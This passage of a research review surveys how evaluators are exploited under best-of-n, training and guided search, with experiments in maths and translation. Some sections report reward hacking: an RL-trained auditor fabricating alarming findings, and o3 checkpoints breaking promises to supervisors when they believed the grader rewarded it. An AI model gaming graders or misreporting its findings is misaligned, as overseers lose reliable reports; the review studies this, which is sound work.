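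One experiment trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters against several evaluators, using another evaluator, ArmoRM, as the gold model in place of human judgement. All the scores were put on the same overall scale. One of the evaluators was an altered copy of ArmoRM that kept its rankings but moved its scores closer together.

| Evaluator | Variance on the model's outputs | Accuracy on the model's outputs | Accuracy on other outputs |
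|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on other outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed gold model raised the true score much more slowly than evaluators that made many mistakes. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with one flawed evaluator even beat training on the gold score. With longer training, the true score levelled off sooner under a flawed evaluator, and could decline. Evaluators that were accurate on other outputs but inaccurate on the model's own tended to train it poorly and cause reward hacking.

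Slow learning and exploitation are easy to confuse in an experiment that stops early. A training run with an evaluator whose scores fall in a narrow range may look safe only because the model has barely changed yet. Razin and colleagues also found that the best evaluator depends on the model being trained, which may partly explain the mismatch between selection and training in RewardBench 2.

### Distrusting unusual answers

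Work on the final-selector role has since moved to tasks with exact answers, where the true score is known. *From Curiosity to Caution* tests a way to lower the scores of outputs that the evaluator is unlikely to judge reliably. A small network learns to predict the evaluator's internal activity on ordinary responses. Its predictions are worse on unusual responses, and the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the score. The name comes from "curiosity" methods in reinforcement learning, which reward an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly.

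The researchers sampled up to 512 answers per question from a language model with 3 billion parameters. The small network was trained only on answers to school maths problems from the GSM8K collection. Its training data included nothing from MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, or BigBench-Hard, which has mixed reasoning tasks. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy at 512.

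| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Evaluator minus the penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Smallest prediction error alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline in accuracy and raised the peak. A version that predicts the activity of a random network, as the original curiosity method does, worked much less well. With the same penalty weight, its accuracy at 512 candidates was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the version based on the evaluator.

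In the bottom row, ignoring the evaluator and returning the most ordinary answer worked best on two of the three tests. On those tests, using the evaluator to select answers did harm at every setting tried, and the penalty helped partly by outweighing the evaluator's score. Choosing ordinary answers works when the model's typical answer is better than its odd ones. But it would also reject a correct answer for being unusual, which is the drawback Shah saw in relying on plans that people have already tried.

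Two newer evaluators of similar size showed the same rise and fall on GSM8K, but Gui and colleagues rarely found such failures in the evaluators they tested. So best-of-n can badly exploit an evaluator even on simple arithmetic, but how often this happens depends heavily on the evaluator. The experiments don't test the penalty as part of a training reward. A system trained on that reward could learn to write outputs that are both overrated and easy to predict.

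### What training leaves behind

Removing the evaluator from a best-of-n system leaves the base model unchanged, but a model trained on the evaluator's scores keeps the behaviours that scored highly, even on tasks that no evaluator scored.

The score need not reward these habits directly. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers contain a numbered list, compared with 40% of the wrong ones, so that half of all answers contain a list. If an update multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.5 and that of wrong answers by 0.5, the share with a list rises to 55%, although the reward did not depend on lists. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, gives the general rule that the average of a trait changes by the trait's covariance with the factor by which each output's probability is multiplied.

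*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on a simulated model with a short list of possible actions. The reward depended on an action's quality, and the researchers gave actions a separate trait correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and became less common when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait could not spread if no action displayed it.

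Best-of-n does the same to the outputs it returns, so such side effects aren't unique to training. Training makes them permanent and lets them build up over many updates. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar rule for a real system, the large language model Beam. How much a behaviour grows depends on how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much better than average it scores. The average reward rises at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, which fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a narrow spread slows training. With one constant fitted on a single run, the rule's predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

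Training can also turn a rare way of fooling a judge into a model's usual behaviour. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model as an auditor to look for hidden faults in other models. They tried two scores for single investigations. One measured how concerning the findings were, and the other was a yes-or-no score on models with a planted fault. The auditor exploited both, by manufacturing alarming findings or by announcing conclusions it hadn't established. The researchers knew what the planted fault was, but their score failed to measure whether the auditor had really found it.

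Asking the judge to compare two investigations of the same model worked better. The researchers also had to include models without planted faults, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. The judge was a general language model rather than one trained on human ratings, but its score had the same role as a learned evaluator's.

### Whether training makes a model aim at its grader

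Turner's argument doesn't settle whether ordinary training produces agents that aim at high evaluations. Good behaviour during training doesn't settle this either, because a model that aims to do what its developers want and one that aims at high evaluations can look as similar as the two CoinRun agents.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks earns reward. The researchers train two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. If the copies then behave differently and each sides with its supposed grader, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about reward. The researchers avoid stating the grader's preference in the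 prompt because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test.

They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
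|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the larger change was the fall to 9% once it believed that honesty was to its advantage.

Reinforcement learning apparently made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than simply making later versions absorb documents more thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues checked this with 14 coding tests and harmless preferences, such as whether to write double quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between the grader's preferences and those of users or developers, later versions favoured the grader's more, although the trend varied between tests. The versions differed little when the conflict was between users and developers. In a separate test,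 training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The evidence concerns graders in general and doesn't isolate the effect of a model of human approval. The study's documents about honesty described the automated grader of tasks with checkable answers. A system trained on a proof checker's verdicts could likewise learn to aim for a passing verdict from the checker. That does little harm in proofs, but the habit may carry over to tasks with weaker graders.

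More varied training might strengthen the habit of working out what the grader rewards, because that habit raises reward in nearly every task, while one like adding comments to code helps only in coding tasks. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training tasks are diverse enough. For real systems, this is still a hypothesis. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for testing such ideas, called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

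A best-of-n search can't create a tendency to write what a grader will score highly, but it can inherit one from the base model. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than the initial training on text. Many of the models that supply candidates have therefore been trained extensively with graders. If such a model guesses what the selector rewards, the pool may contain candidates written to score well, and selection is then less safe than the mathematics of independent errors implies.

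### Training on selected outputs

Selection also becomes training when engineers fine-tune a model on its highest-scoring outputs, a method usually called rejection sampling. Lambert describes the later stages of training as repeated rounds of generating outputs, scoring them and updating the model. Fine-tuning on the best outputs is one way to do that update. Over repeated rounds, the evaluator becomes a training reward, even though each round looks like harmless reranking followed by ordinary imitation.

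Suppose a model draws 16 answers to each prompt, and engineers train it to imitate the winners perfectly. A single answer from the new model is as strongly selected as the best of 16 from the old one. The best of 16 from the new model matches the best of 256 from the old one, and $k$ rounds match best-of-$16^k$. The most that any output's probability can be multiplied by also rises from 16 to $16^k$. The table applies this to the best-of-n curve from earlier, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$.

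| Rounds | Draws per prompt in total | Equivalent number of candidates | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 32 | 256 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 48 | 4,096 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 80 | about 1 million | 1.01 |
| 10 | 160 | about 1 trillion | −0.18 |

Ten rounds use only 160 draws per prompt and leave the model worse than it was at the start. Ordinary best-of-n would need far too many draws to go this far. The exact turning point means little, because the later rows extend the curve far beyond the 60,000 candidates that Gao and colleagues tested and because real imitation is imperfect.

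Retraining the evaluator on fresh human comparisons between rounds should help, because the comparisons cover the outputs the model now produces. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a reinforcement learning run into $k$ such rounds raises the final gold score by $\beta d \ln k$. They derived this from their curve and did not test it, and it assumes that each new evaluator is as good on the new outputs as the first was on the old ones.

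If a separate proof checker decides which outputs enter the training set, it keeps out invalid proofs even when the evaluator overrates them. But the evaluator can still bias which valid proofs are collected. Suppose half of the valid proofs a model can write are long, but the evaluator guiding the search scores long proofs higher, so 80% of the proofs collected are long. A model trained on them will write more long proofs, even after the evaluator is switched off.

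## Experiments with step-by-step search

Gao and colleagues left beam search for future work. Others have since tested it, mostly on mathematics problems with known answers. At each step, the evaluator scores a language model's partial solutions, and the search uses the scores to choose which to extend. Because the answers are known, researchers can find where a search went wrong. They can take a partial solution that the search discarded, have the model finish it several times, and see whether any attempt reaches the right answer.

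Most of the evaluators in these experiments predict correctness, not human approval. A program usually produces their training labels. For example, if a model finishes a partial solution 16 times and gets the right answer 12 times, the program gives that partial solution a value of 0.75. Search favours overrated candidates and pruning is permanent whatever the score measures, so both problems also apply to models of human approval. The errors may be different, however. People sometimes approve of an answer because it is long or confident, and a model of their approval can learn to favour such answers, whereas a label based on the known answer doesn't have this bias. Two of the experiments below did use evaluators trained on human judgements, and both evaluators proved exploitable.

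### Good solutions discarded before the check

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested beam search and counted a problem as solved if at least one finished solution was right. This is equivalent to having an exact checker choose among the finished solutions, so the evaluator could reduce the number of problems solved only by pruning.

The researchers used two language models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on the school problems of GSM8K and the harder problems of MATH. They tested two evaluators, a value model and a process reward model, which predicts whether the latest step is correct. The search kept $b$ partial solutions, generated eight continuations of each, and kept the best $b$ of those. For comparison, the researchers had the model write $b$ complete solutions independently, with no evaluator.

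When $b$ was 1, guided search easily beat repeated sampling. With the process reward model on GSM8K, it led by more than 20 percentage points. Repeated sampling had overtaken it once there were 16 solutions, and was about 5 points ahead at 32. With the value model on MATH, repeated sampling caught up at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table shows guided search's lead over repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points, with DeepSeekMath as the generator.

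| Difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The comparison favors guided search, which generates roughly eight times as much text per finished solution because it writes eight continuations for each one it keeps. This extra text partly explains its early lead, but it still falls behind later. The value model's deficit also grew on unfamiliar problems, rising from 23.9 to 32.8 points on level 5 when the training data left out that level.

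To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches in which the value model had chosen 8 of 64 candidates to keep at each step. In 77% to 89% of them, depending on the model and the test, the search had found partial solutions that could still lead to the right answer and then discarded them all. In the rest, the generator had failed to write a usable step. The researchers counted a partial solution as good if at least one of 4 or 16 attempts to finish it succeeded, so a few may have qualified by luck.

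A small risk at each step is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose a search has a 5% chance of discarding every good partial solution at each of ten steps. A good one then survives to the end only 60% of the time. By comparison, if one in ten independently sampled solutions is correct, a set of 32 includes at least one correct solution 97% of the time. Extra samples help repeated sampling on every problem, but they can help beam search only if the evaluator keeps good partial solutions.

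Yu and colleagues also tried replacing the fixed cut with random sampling that gives higher-scoring candidates better odds. At their highest temperature, scores barely affect selection. If scores run from 0 to 1, the best candidate's odds are only about 10% better than the worst one's. Sampling at this temperature still kept at least one good partial solution more often than keeping the evaluator's top eight did, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 points on the unfamiliar level-5 problems. This measure favours variety because one good survivor is enough, and the highest-scoring candidates may be near-copies with the same mistake. It also covers only single selection steps, not whole searches.

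In this experiment the check rejected every wrong answer, so the evaluator couldn't cause a bad output. With enough samples, guided search still did worse than unguided search when both used the check.

### Flawed solutions that score well

Without a separate check, a search can also return a wrong solution that the evaluator overrates. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 MATH problems, using the same evaluator and a version of Google's PaLM 2. Both methods added up the evaluator's scores for all solutions that reached the same answer and returned the answer with the highest total. Only beam search also used the evaluator to choose which steps to extend.

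Beam search did much better than best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often fell behind. On the easier problems, beam search became less accurate with larger budgets, while best-of-n did not. Beam search was consistently better on moderately hard problems, and neither method made much progress on the hardest ones. Snell and colleagues suggest that the evaluator is already mostly right about easy problems, so further optimisation mainly amplifies the features it wrongly rewards. Guidance helps more on harder problems, where the generator rarely finds the right answer on its own.

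The outputs also showed signs of exploitation. Some solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others had only one or two steps. Lookahead search, which writes a few steps further before scoring each candidate, performed worst at a given budget. Snell and colleagues attribute this to exploitation, since lookahead optimises the score hardest. But looking three steps ahead also makes each beam use four times as much of the budget, so a budget of 256 allows only 64 beams. We can't tell from this comparison whether exploitation or the smaller number of beams explains the result.

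On easy problems, using the evaluator both to guide the search and to select the final answer did more damage than using it only to select the final answer, as one would expect from the mathematics of selecting at every step.

Snell and colleagues had first tried an evaluator trained on PRM800K, a public dataset of human judgements on individual steps in GPT-4's solutions. Even best-of-n exploited it easily. They suspected this was because PaLM 2's solutions differed too much from GPT-4's, so they switched to automatic labels based on PaLM 2's own solutions. The evaluator may therefore have failed more because the text was unfamiliar than because it was trained on human judgements.

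In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) searched for summaries of Reddit posts that would get a high score, using a score learned from people's preferences between such summaries. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate evaluator. The trained model approximates the optimal KL-penalised model for a score learned from those comparisons. Searching for text that is likely under the trained model therefore amounts to searching for a high learned score, with a penalty for text that is unlikely under the original model.

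GPT-4 compared generated summaries of 256 posts with the summaries people had preferred. Searching with five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points over ordinary generation. With more than five beams, the summaries became extremely long and won less often, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. The model had already been trained on the same preferences, so the decline shows what search can add to the effects of training and doesn't show how search would affect a model without that training.

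### How good the guide has to be

The same search can help or harm depending on the score it uses. Dalal and colleagues tested this on 5,975 questions in subjects from mathematics to medicine. They ran beam search with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two scores. The first score was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model that wrote it and requires no extra training. Lower perplexity counted as better. The second score came from a process reward model trained on automatically labelled mathematics solutions. At width $k$, the search kept the best $k$ of $k^2$ candidates at each step, so at width 1 there was no selection.

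| Model | Perplexity, width 1 → 4 | Process reward model, width 1 → 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

Guiding the search with perplexity did not improve Qwen's results and lowered those of the other two models by 5.4 and 3.9 points. Using the process reward model instead raised results by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The standard errors, which include differences between subjects, are as high as 3.7 points, so the losses are less certain than the difference between perplexity and the reward model. That difference fits the researchers' formula for the largest useful pool, although they did not measure the quantities the formula needs. They stopped at width 4 because a single run on one subject took about a week on one graphics processor. The experiment therefore doesn't show at what width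 a better evaluator would stop helping, or whether best-of-n would have done as well with the same compute.

Dalal and colleagues also examined 25 questions that Mistral answered correctly with a single sample but incorrectly with a width-4 search guided by perplexity. The wrong solution consistently had the better score. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search for high scores nearly always finds a higher-scoring solution than a single sample does, even when that solution is right. The margins are more informative. In 44% of 2,770 selections on biology questions, the top two candidates' scores differed by less than 0.1, and in one case a wrong answer beat the right one by 0.009.

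A model's own confidence doesn't seem to become a better search guide as the model gets larger. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested beam search guided by likelihood with eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters, on contest mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Accuracy stayed flat or fell as the beam widened. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, it dropped sharply beyond a width of two.

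A trained evaluator can also be a poor guide if it learned from another model's solutions. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) compared seven process reward models on mathematics problems. Best-of-n usually beat step-by-step search with some of them, while step-by-step search did better with others. The researchers attribute this to text unlike the evaluator's training data, which does more harm when the evaluator selects every step. They also compared two evaluators, one trained on solutions averaging 237 tokens and the other on solutions averaging 333. With the same generator and budget, search guided by the second produced nearly twice as much text. In a case study, the first evaluator favoured short, incorrect solutions.

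Even a well-matched evaluator is less informative about early steps. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, used a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and the process reward model built for it. The correlation between an evaluator's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of this drop is unavoidable because the final answer also depends on the steps that remain. But a search that prunes early has to rely on these less informative scores. The table gives average accuracy across 23 sets of problems.

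| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Majority vote among eight solutions | 71.4% |
| Beam search with four beams | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of eight solutions is correct | 79.8% |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search did about as well as best-of-8 but generated considerably more text. Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring partial solution and returns the first one it completes. Unlike a classical planner, it had no goal test, so the search ended even if that solution was wrong.

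### Changing only the final choice

The clearest test of whether guidance is exploited less would run one guided search and compare the answers chosen by the evaluator's score, by a vote, and by an exact checker. Any difference would come only from how the final answer was chosen. The available experiments test parts of this comparison separately.

The table above shows that, with unguided sampling, the evaluator chose a wrong solution on about 7 problems in 100 even though the model had written at least one correct one. An exact checker would recover these correct solutions without generating new candidates. It can't recover the solutions that Yu and colleagues found the search had pruned, because those never reach the final selection.

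*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* compares ways to choose among finished solutions to 500 MATH problems. The choice of method mattered mainly when the evaluator was weaker. With Skywork-PRM-7B, the weaker evaluator, returning the highest-scoring solution gave 83.0% to 85.8% accuracy, depending on how the researchers combined the step scores, while a plain majority vote gave 86.8%. With a stronger evaluator from the Qwen family, every method gave 87.4% to 87.8%. The researchers credit the difference to the Qwen evaluator's training data, from which a language model had removed wrongly labelled steps.

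A vote can also be weighted by the evaluator's scores. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, prove that as the number of samples grows, such a vote converges on the answer with the highest share of samples multiplied by average score. Suppose the correct answer appears in 30% of samples with an average score of 0.6, and a wrong answer appears in 40% with an average of 0.4. A plain vote returns the wrong answer, but a weighted vote returns the correct one, by 0.18 to 0.16. Now suppose one sample in 1,000 gives a different wrong answer that alone gets a perfect score of 1. Best-of-5,000 returns that answer 99% of the time, but its weight in the vote is only 0.001. A vote is therefore much harder to exploit with rare, overrated outputs. Voting works only if different solutions can reach the same answer, as in mathematics but not essay writing.

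Wu and colleagues combine the vote with a gentler form of guidance called REBASE, which divides the search budget so that lower-scoring partial solutions get fewer continuations. If three partial solutions score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and share 16 continuations, a temperature of 1 gives them 8, 5 and 3. A temperature of 0.2 gives them 14, 2 and 0, which prunes the lowest-scoring one.

The experiment holds the final choice fixed, because both REBASE and ordinary sampling end in a score-weighted vote by the same evaluator.

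| Generator | Ordinary sampling | REBASE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% with 256 solutions | 45.0% with 32 |
| Llemma-7B | 45.5% with 256 | 46.8% with 32 |
| Llemma-34B | 46.7% with 64 | 49.2% with 32 |

With the 7-billion-parameter models, guidance gave better results with about a seventh of the computation. The gains came mainly on hard problems, as in the experiments by Snell and colleagues. This is good evidence that a guide can save computation, at least at these sizes, when it rarely eliminates a partial solution and no single score determines the answer.

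However, a vote after a guided search isn't independent of the evaluator, because the evaluator affected which solutions were included. Suppose the guide in the earlier example triples the odds of the overrated answer at each of six steps. The answer's share of the samples rises from 0.1% to 42%, and it now wins the weighted vote easily, though an exact checker would still reject it.

### Board games and looking further ahead

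Search with a learned value model works very well in board games. Programs such as AlphaZero steer a tree search with a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from the current position. The network is trained on the results of finished games, not on human approval. When the search reaches the end of a game, the actual result under the rules replaces the network's estimate. If the network gives a position a 90% chance of winning but the search finds that the opponent can force a win in three moves, the position's value falls to zero. The mathematics experiments without a checker had no such correction, because even a finished solution had only an estimated score.

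This correction works only for positions that the search reaches. Early in a game of Go, the end may be 200 moves away, and nearly all the values in the search tree are estimates. An error survives if its refutation is too deep for the search to find, or is in a branch that looks too poor to explore. The program also has to commit to one move at a time, so it may discover the error too late. In 2022 researchers trained an adversary that regularly beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human, by leading it into a kind of position that its network misjudged. Giving KataGo more search made the attack less successful but didn't stop it.

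Deeper search can even make decisions worse, because it usually compares more estimates. Suppose the player of a one-player game chooses between two moves. Move A leads through forced steps to one position worth 5. Move B leads to eight possible positions, each worth 4. Every estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If the player estimates each move once, B looks better 24% of the time. If the player looks ahead to the eight positions and gives B the highest of their estimates, B looks better 64% of the time. If the game ends at those positions and the rules give their exact values, the player always chooses A.

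The computer scientist Dana Nau described this effect around 1980 in artificial two-player games, and researchers call it search pathology. Dalal and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which deeper tree search with a learned value function made reinforcement learning agents perform worse. Deeper search normally improves play in chess and Go, however. A likely reason is that neighbouring positions tend to have similar values and estimates become more accurate as the game approaches its end.

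### The error that more search can't remove

A recent analysis of beam search separates the harm done by pruning from the harm done by the final choice. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, study a search in which the base model's own likelihood is the guide and a learned evaluator picks among the finished solutions. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and the best solution has quality 1, the expected loss is at most

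$$P(\text{the search discards the best solution}) + \epsilon_{\text{opt}} + 2\sqrt{\bar C\,\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ bounds the evaluator's error on the best solution, $\epsilon^2$ bounds its average squared error on the base model's outputs, and $\bar C$ is one divided by the base model's probability of writing the best solution. Drawing more samples at each step shrinks the first term exponentially. The other two terms depend on the evaluator and don't shrink with more samples or a wider beam.

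The last term can be large even with a good evaluator. If the average squared error is 0.01 and the base model has an 80% chance of choosing the right continuation at each step, the term is 0.61 for a ten-step solution. With 20 steps it exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Actual losses may be much smaller than this upper bound, but He and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\bar C\,\epsilon^2}$.

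Their method, CF-Beam, reduces the first term by removing tokens whose estimated probability falls below a threshold. Ordinary beam search estimates a token's probability from how often it appears in a sample. A one-in-a-million token that happens to appear once in 100 draws gets an estimate of 1%, and enough such accidents can push the right token out of the beam. If the right token has probability $1/C$, CF-Beam needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $C$, while ordinary beam search can need about $C^2$. The proof for ordinary beam search uses an example with a vocabulary of more than six million tokens, far more than real language models have. In simulations, CF-Beam's advantage was largest when a single sample had only a 1% chance of being correct, and it shrank as the problems became easier.

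The guarantee rests on the strong assumption that, at every step, the beginning of the best solution is more likely under the base model than any other beginning of the same length. The best solution is then also the most likely one under the base model, so finding it doesn't require an evaluator. He et al. analyse a version that returns the most likely solution in the final beam, and its bound doesn't depend on evaluator error. They also give an example where the assumption fails and a beam of width one discards the best solution at least three times in four, however many samples it draws. The assumption probably fails on many real problems, since Dalal et al. and Agarwal et al. found that wider searches guided by a model's own confidence either didn't improve accuracy or reduced it.

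## Experiments judged by people

A gold reward model may share the evaluator's mistakes, and most writing has no known answer to check against. Human raters are slower and less consistent, but they don't pick up an evaluator's faults from shared training data. The most evidence from human raters is in machine translation, where researchers have collected human ratings for years, trained evaluators on them, and used those evaluators to choose among candidate translations.

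They call the evaluators metrics. COMET and MetricX, two widely used families, predict how a human rater would score a translation. There are two common ways to choose with a metric. In quality estimation, the metric compares each candidate with the source text, and the system returns the one with the highest score, which is ordinary best-of-n. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that compares a translation with a reference translation, and lets the candidates serve as references for each other:

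$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in C} \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y' \in C} u(y, y'),$$

where $C$ is the set of candidates and $u(y,y')$ is the metric's score for $y$ when $y'$ is the reference. MBR therefore returns the candidate that agrees best with the others. Both methods make the metric a final selector with no separate check.

### Gains that raters didn't find

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 candidate translations of each text segment and used various metrics to choose among them. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always writes the most probable next token and uses no metric. For six language pairs, raters marked every error in the translations of 400 segments. The marks add up to a score from 0 to 25, where lower is better. The same rater assessed every version of a given segment, so a strict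 rater couldn't put one method at a disadvantage.

The automatic scores suggested a large improvement. Across 14 language pairs, choosing with MetricX cut the average MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.66. It also raised the score on XCOMET-XXL, a metric from the other family, from 82.3 to 85.5. But the raters found no general improvement over greedy decoding from any single metric. In four cases they found the chosen translations significantly worse, including those chosen with MetricX from Chinese into English and with MetricX-QE from English into Malayalam. Other learned metrics had scored those translations significantly better than the greedy ones, so a second metric is a poor check on the first.

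The raters' scores for Chinese user reviews show what went wrong. MetricX-QE is the version of MetricX that needs no reference.

| Errors per segment, Chinese to English | Greedy | Chosen by MetricX | Chosen by MetricX-QE | Chosen by an ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy | 1.23 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 1.35 |
| Other | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Total | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 2.06 |

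Choosing translations by a single metric more than halved the fluency errors but nearly doubled the accuracy errors. In one segment, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers, in Chinese, that it hasn't and will go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both picked a smooth English version that says the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave that version 10 points for inaccuracy and the greedy translation none. Kovacs and colleagues suggest this happens partly because MetricX compares candidates only with each other and ignores the source. A fluent mistake shared by many candidates therefore counts as agreement.

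The ensemble in the last column did better. It ranks all 128 candidates under each of several metrics and returns the one with the best average rank. It mixes learned metrics with older ones that count the words or characters a translation shares with the references. Over all six language pairs, raters clearly preferred its choices to greedy decoding (p < 0.001). In the seller example, two other COMET metrics scored the false version well below the greedy one, and the ensemble chose a correct translation. The ensemble helps to the extent that its metrics make different mistakes, as with the ensembles in gold-score experiments. A combination of only MetricX and MetricX-QE did worse than greedy decoding on all three kinds of Chinese text.

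The overall pattern is exploitation, but the smaller differences could be noise because the study used one translation model and one rater per translation.

### Wrong numbers and names

Selecting outputs with a metric can also reveal which errors it penalises too little. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used COMET to choose among 100 candidate translations between English and German. The chosen translations often had the wrong numbers or names, even when most of the candidates had them right. One gave 1980 as the year a musician left his band, when the source gave 1970.

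They then counted. When chrF++, a measure of shared characters and words, made the choice, 4.6% of numbers were really wrong. With the 2020 version of COMET the figure was 7.2%, and with a 2021 version it was 16.6%. The 2021 version had learned from detailed error annotations, and the 2020 version from overall ratings, so more careful human judgements didn't prevent the problem. (A program flagged the mismatches, and Amrhein and Sennrich checked the flagged numbers by hand.)

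To find the cause, they changed single characters in good translations and recorded how far the 2020 version's score fell. In German-to-English translations, replacing one digit in a number lowered the score by 0.024 on average, while replacing one letter in an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.270, about eleven times as much. Yet a wrong digit misinforms readers, who can usually still understand a misspelt noun.

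This weakness matters less when the metric isn't used to choose translations. Ordinary beam search, which picks translations by the model's own probabilities, got the fewest numbers wrong, so there were few such errors for COMET to miss. A pool of 100 random samples contains more of them, and choosing with COMET doesn't filter them out. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples. They inserted wrong digits and letters into these examples and lowered their scores. The translations chosen with the retrained metric were better, but still had more number errors than those chosen with word-counting measures.

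### Why earlier raters preferred selected translations

Several studies from 2022 and 2023 found that raters preferred translations chosen by a single learned metric, the opposite of what Kovacs and colleagues found. Kovacs and colleagues considered whether unfamiliar kinds of text explained the difference, but saw no consistent effect. They think better translation models are a more likely explanation. Raters in the earlier studies preferred human reference translations to the machine's, whereas in the newer study greedy decoding beat the references in all six language pairs. If selecting by a metric mostly improves fluency, it can add little when the baseline is already fluent, and accuracy errors remain.

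The same result follows if the errors are normally distributed. Suppose the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points and the metric's errors have a standard deviation of 5. Then 80% of the top-scoring candidate's apparent lead over the average is real, and the candidate chosen from 128 is about 23 points better than average. With a stronger model, whose candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of only 2 points, about 14% of the lead is real and the gain is about 2 points. Greedy decoding is often better than the average sample. If it is 3 points better here, it beats choosing with the metric, even though the chosen candidate's metric score is 14 points above average.

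A newer experiment fits this account, though it seems at first to contradict Kovacs and colleagues. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) generated up to 1,024 translations per segment with five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 and chose among them with a small quality-estimation metric from the COMET family. Four bilingual annotators then scored 50 English-to-Japanese segments from 0 to 100.

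| Model size (parameters) | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
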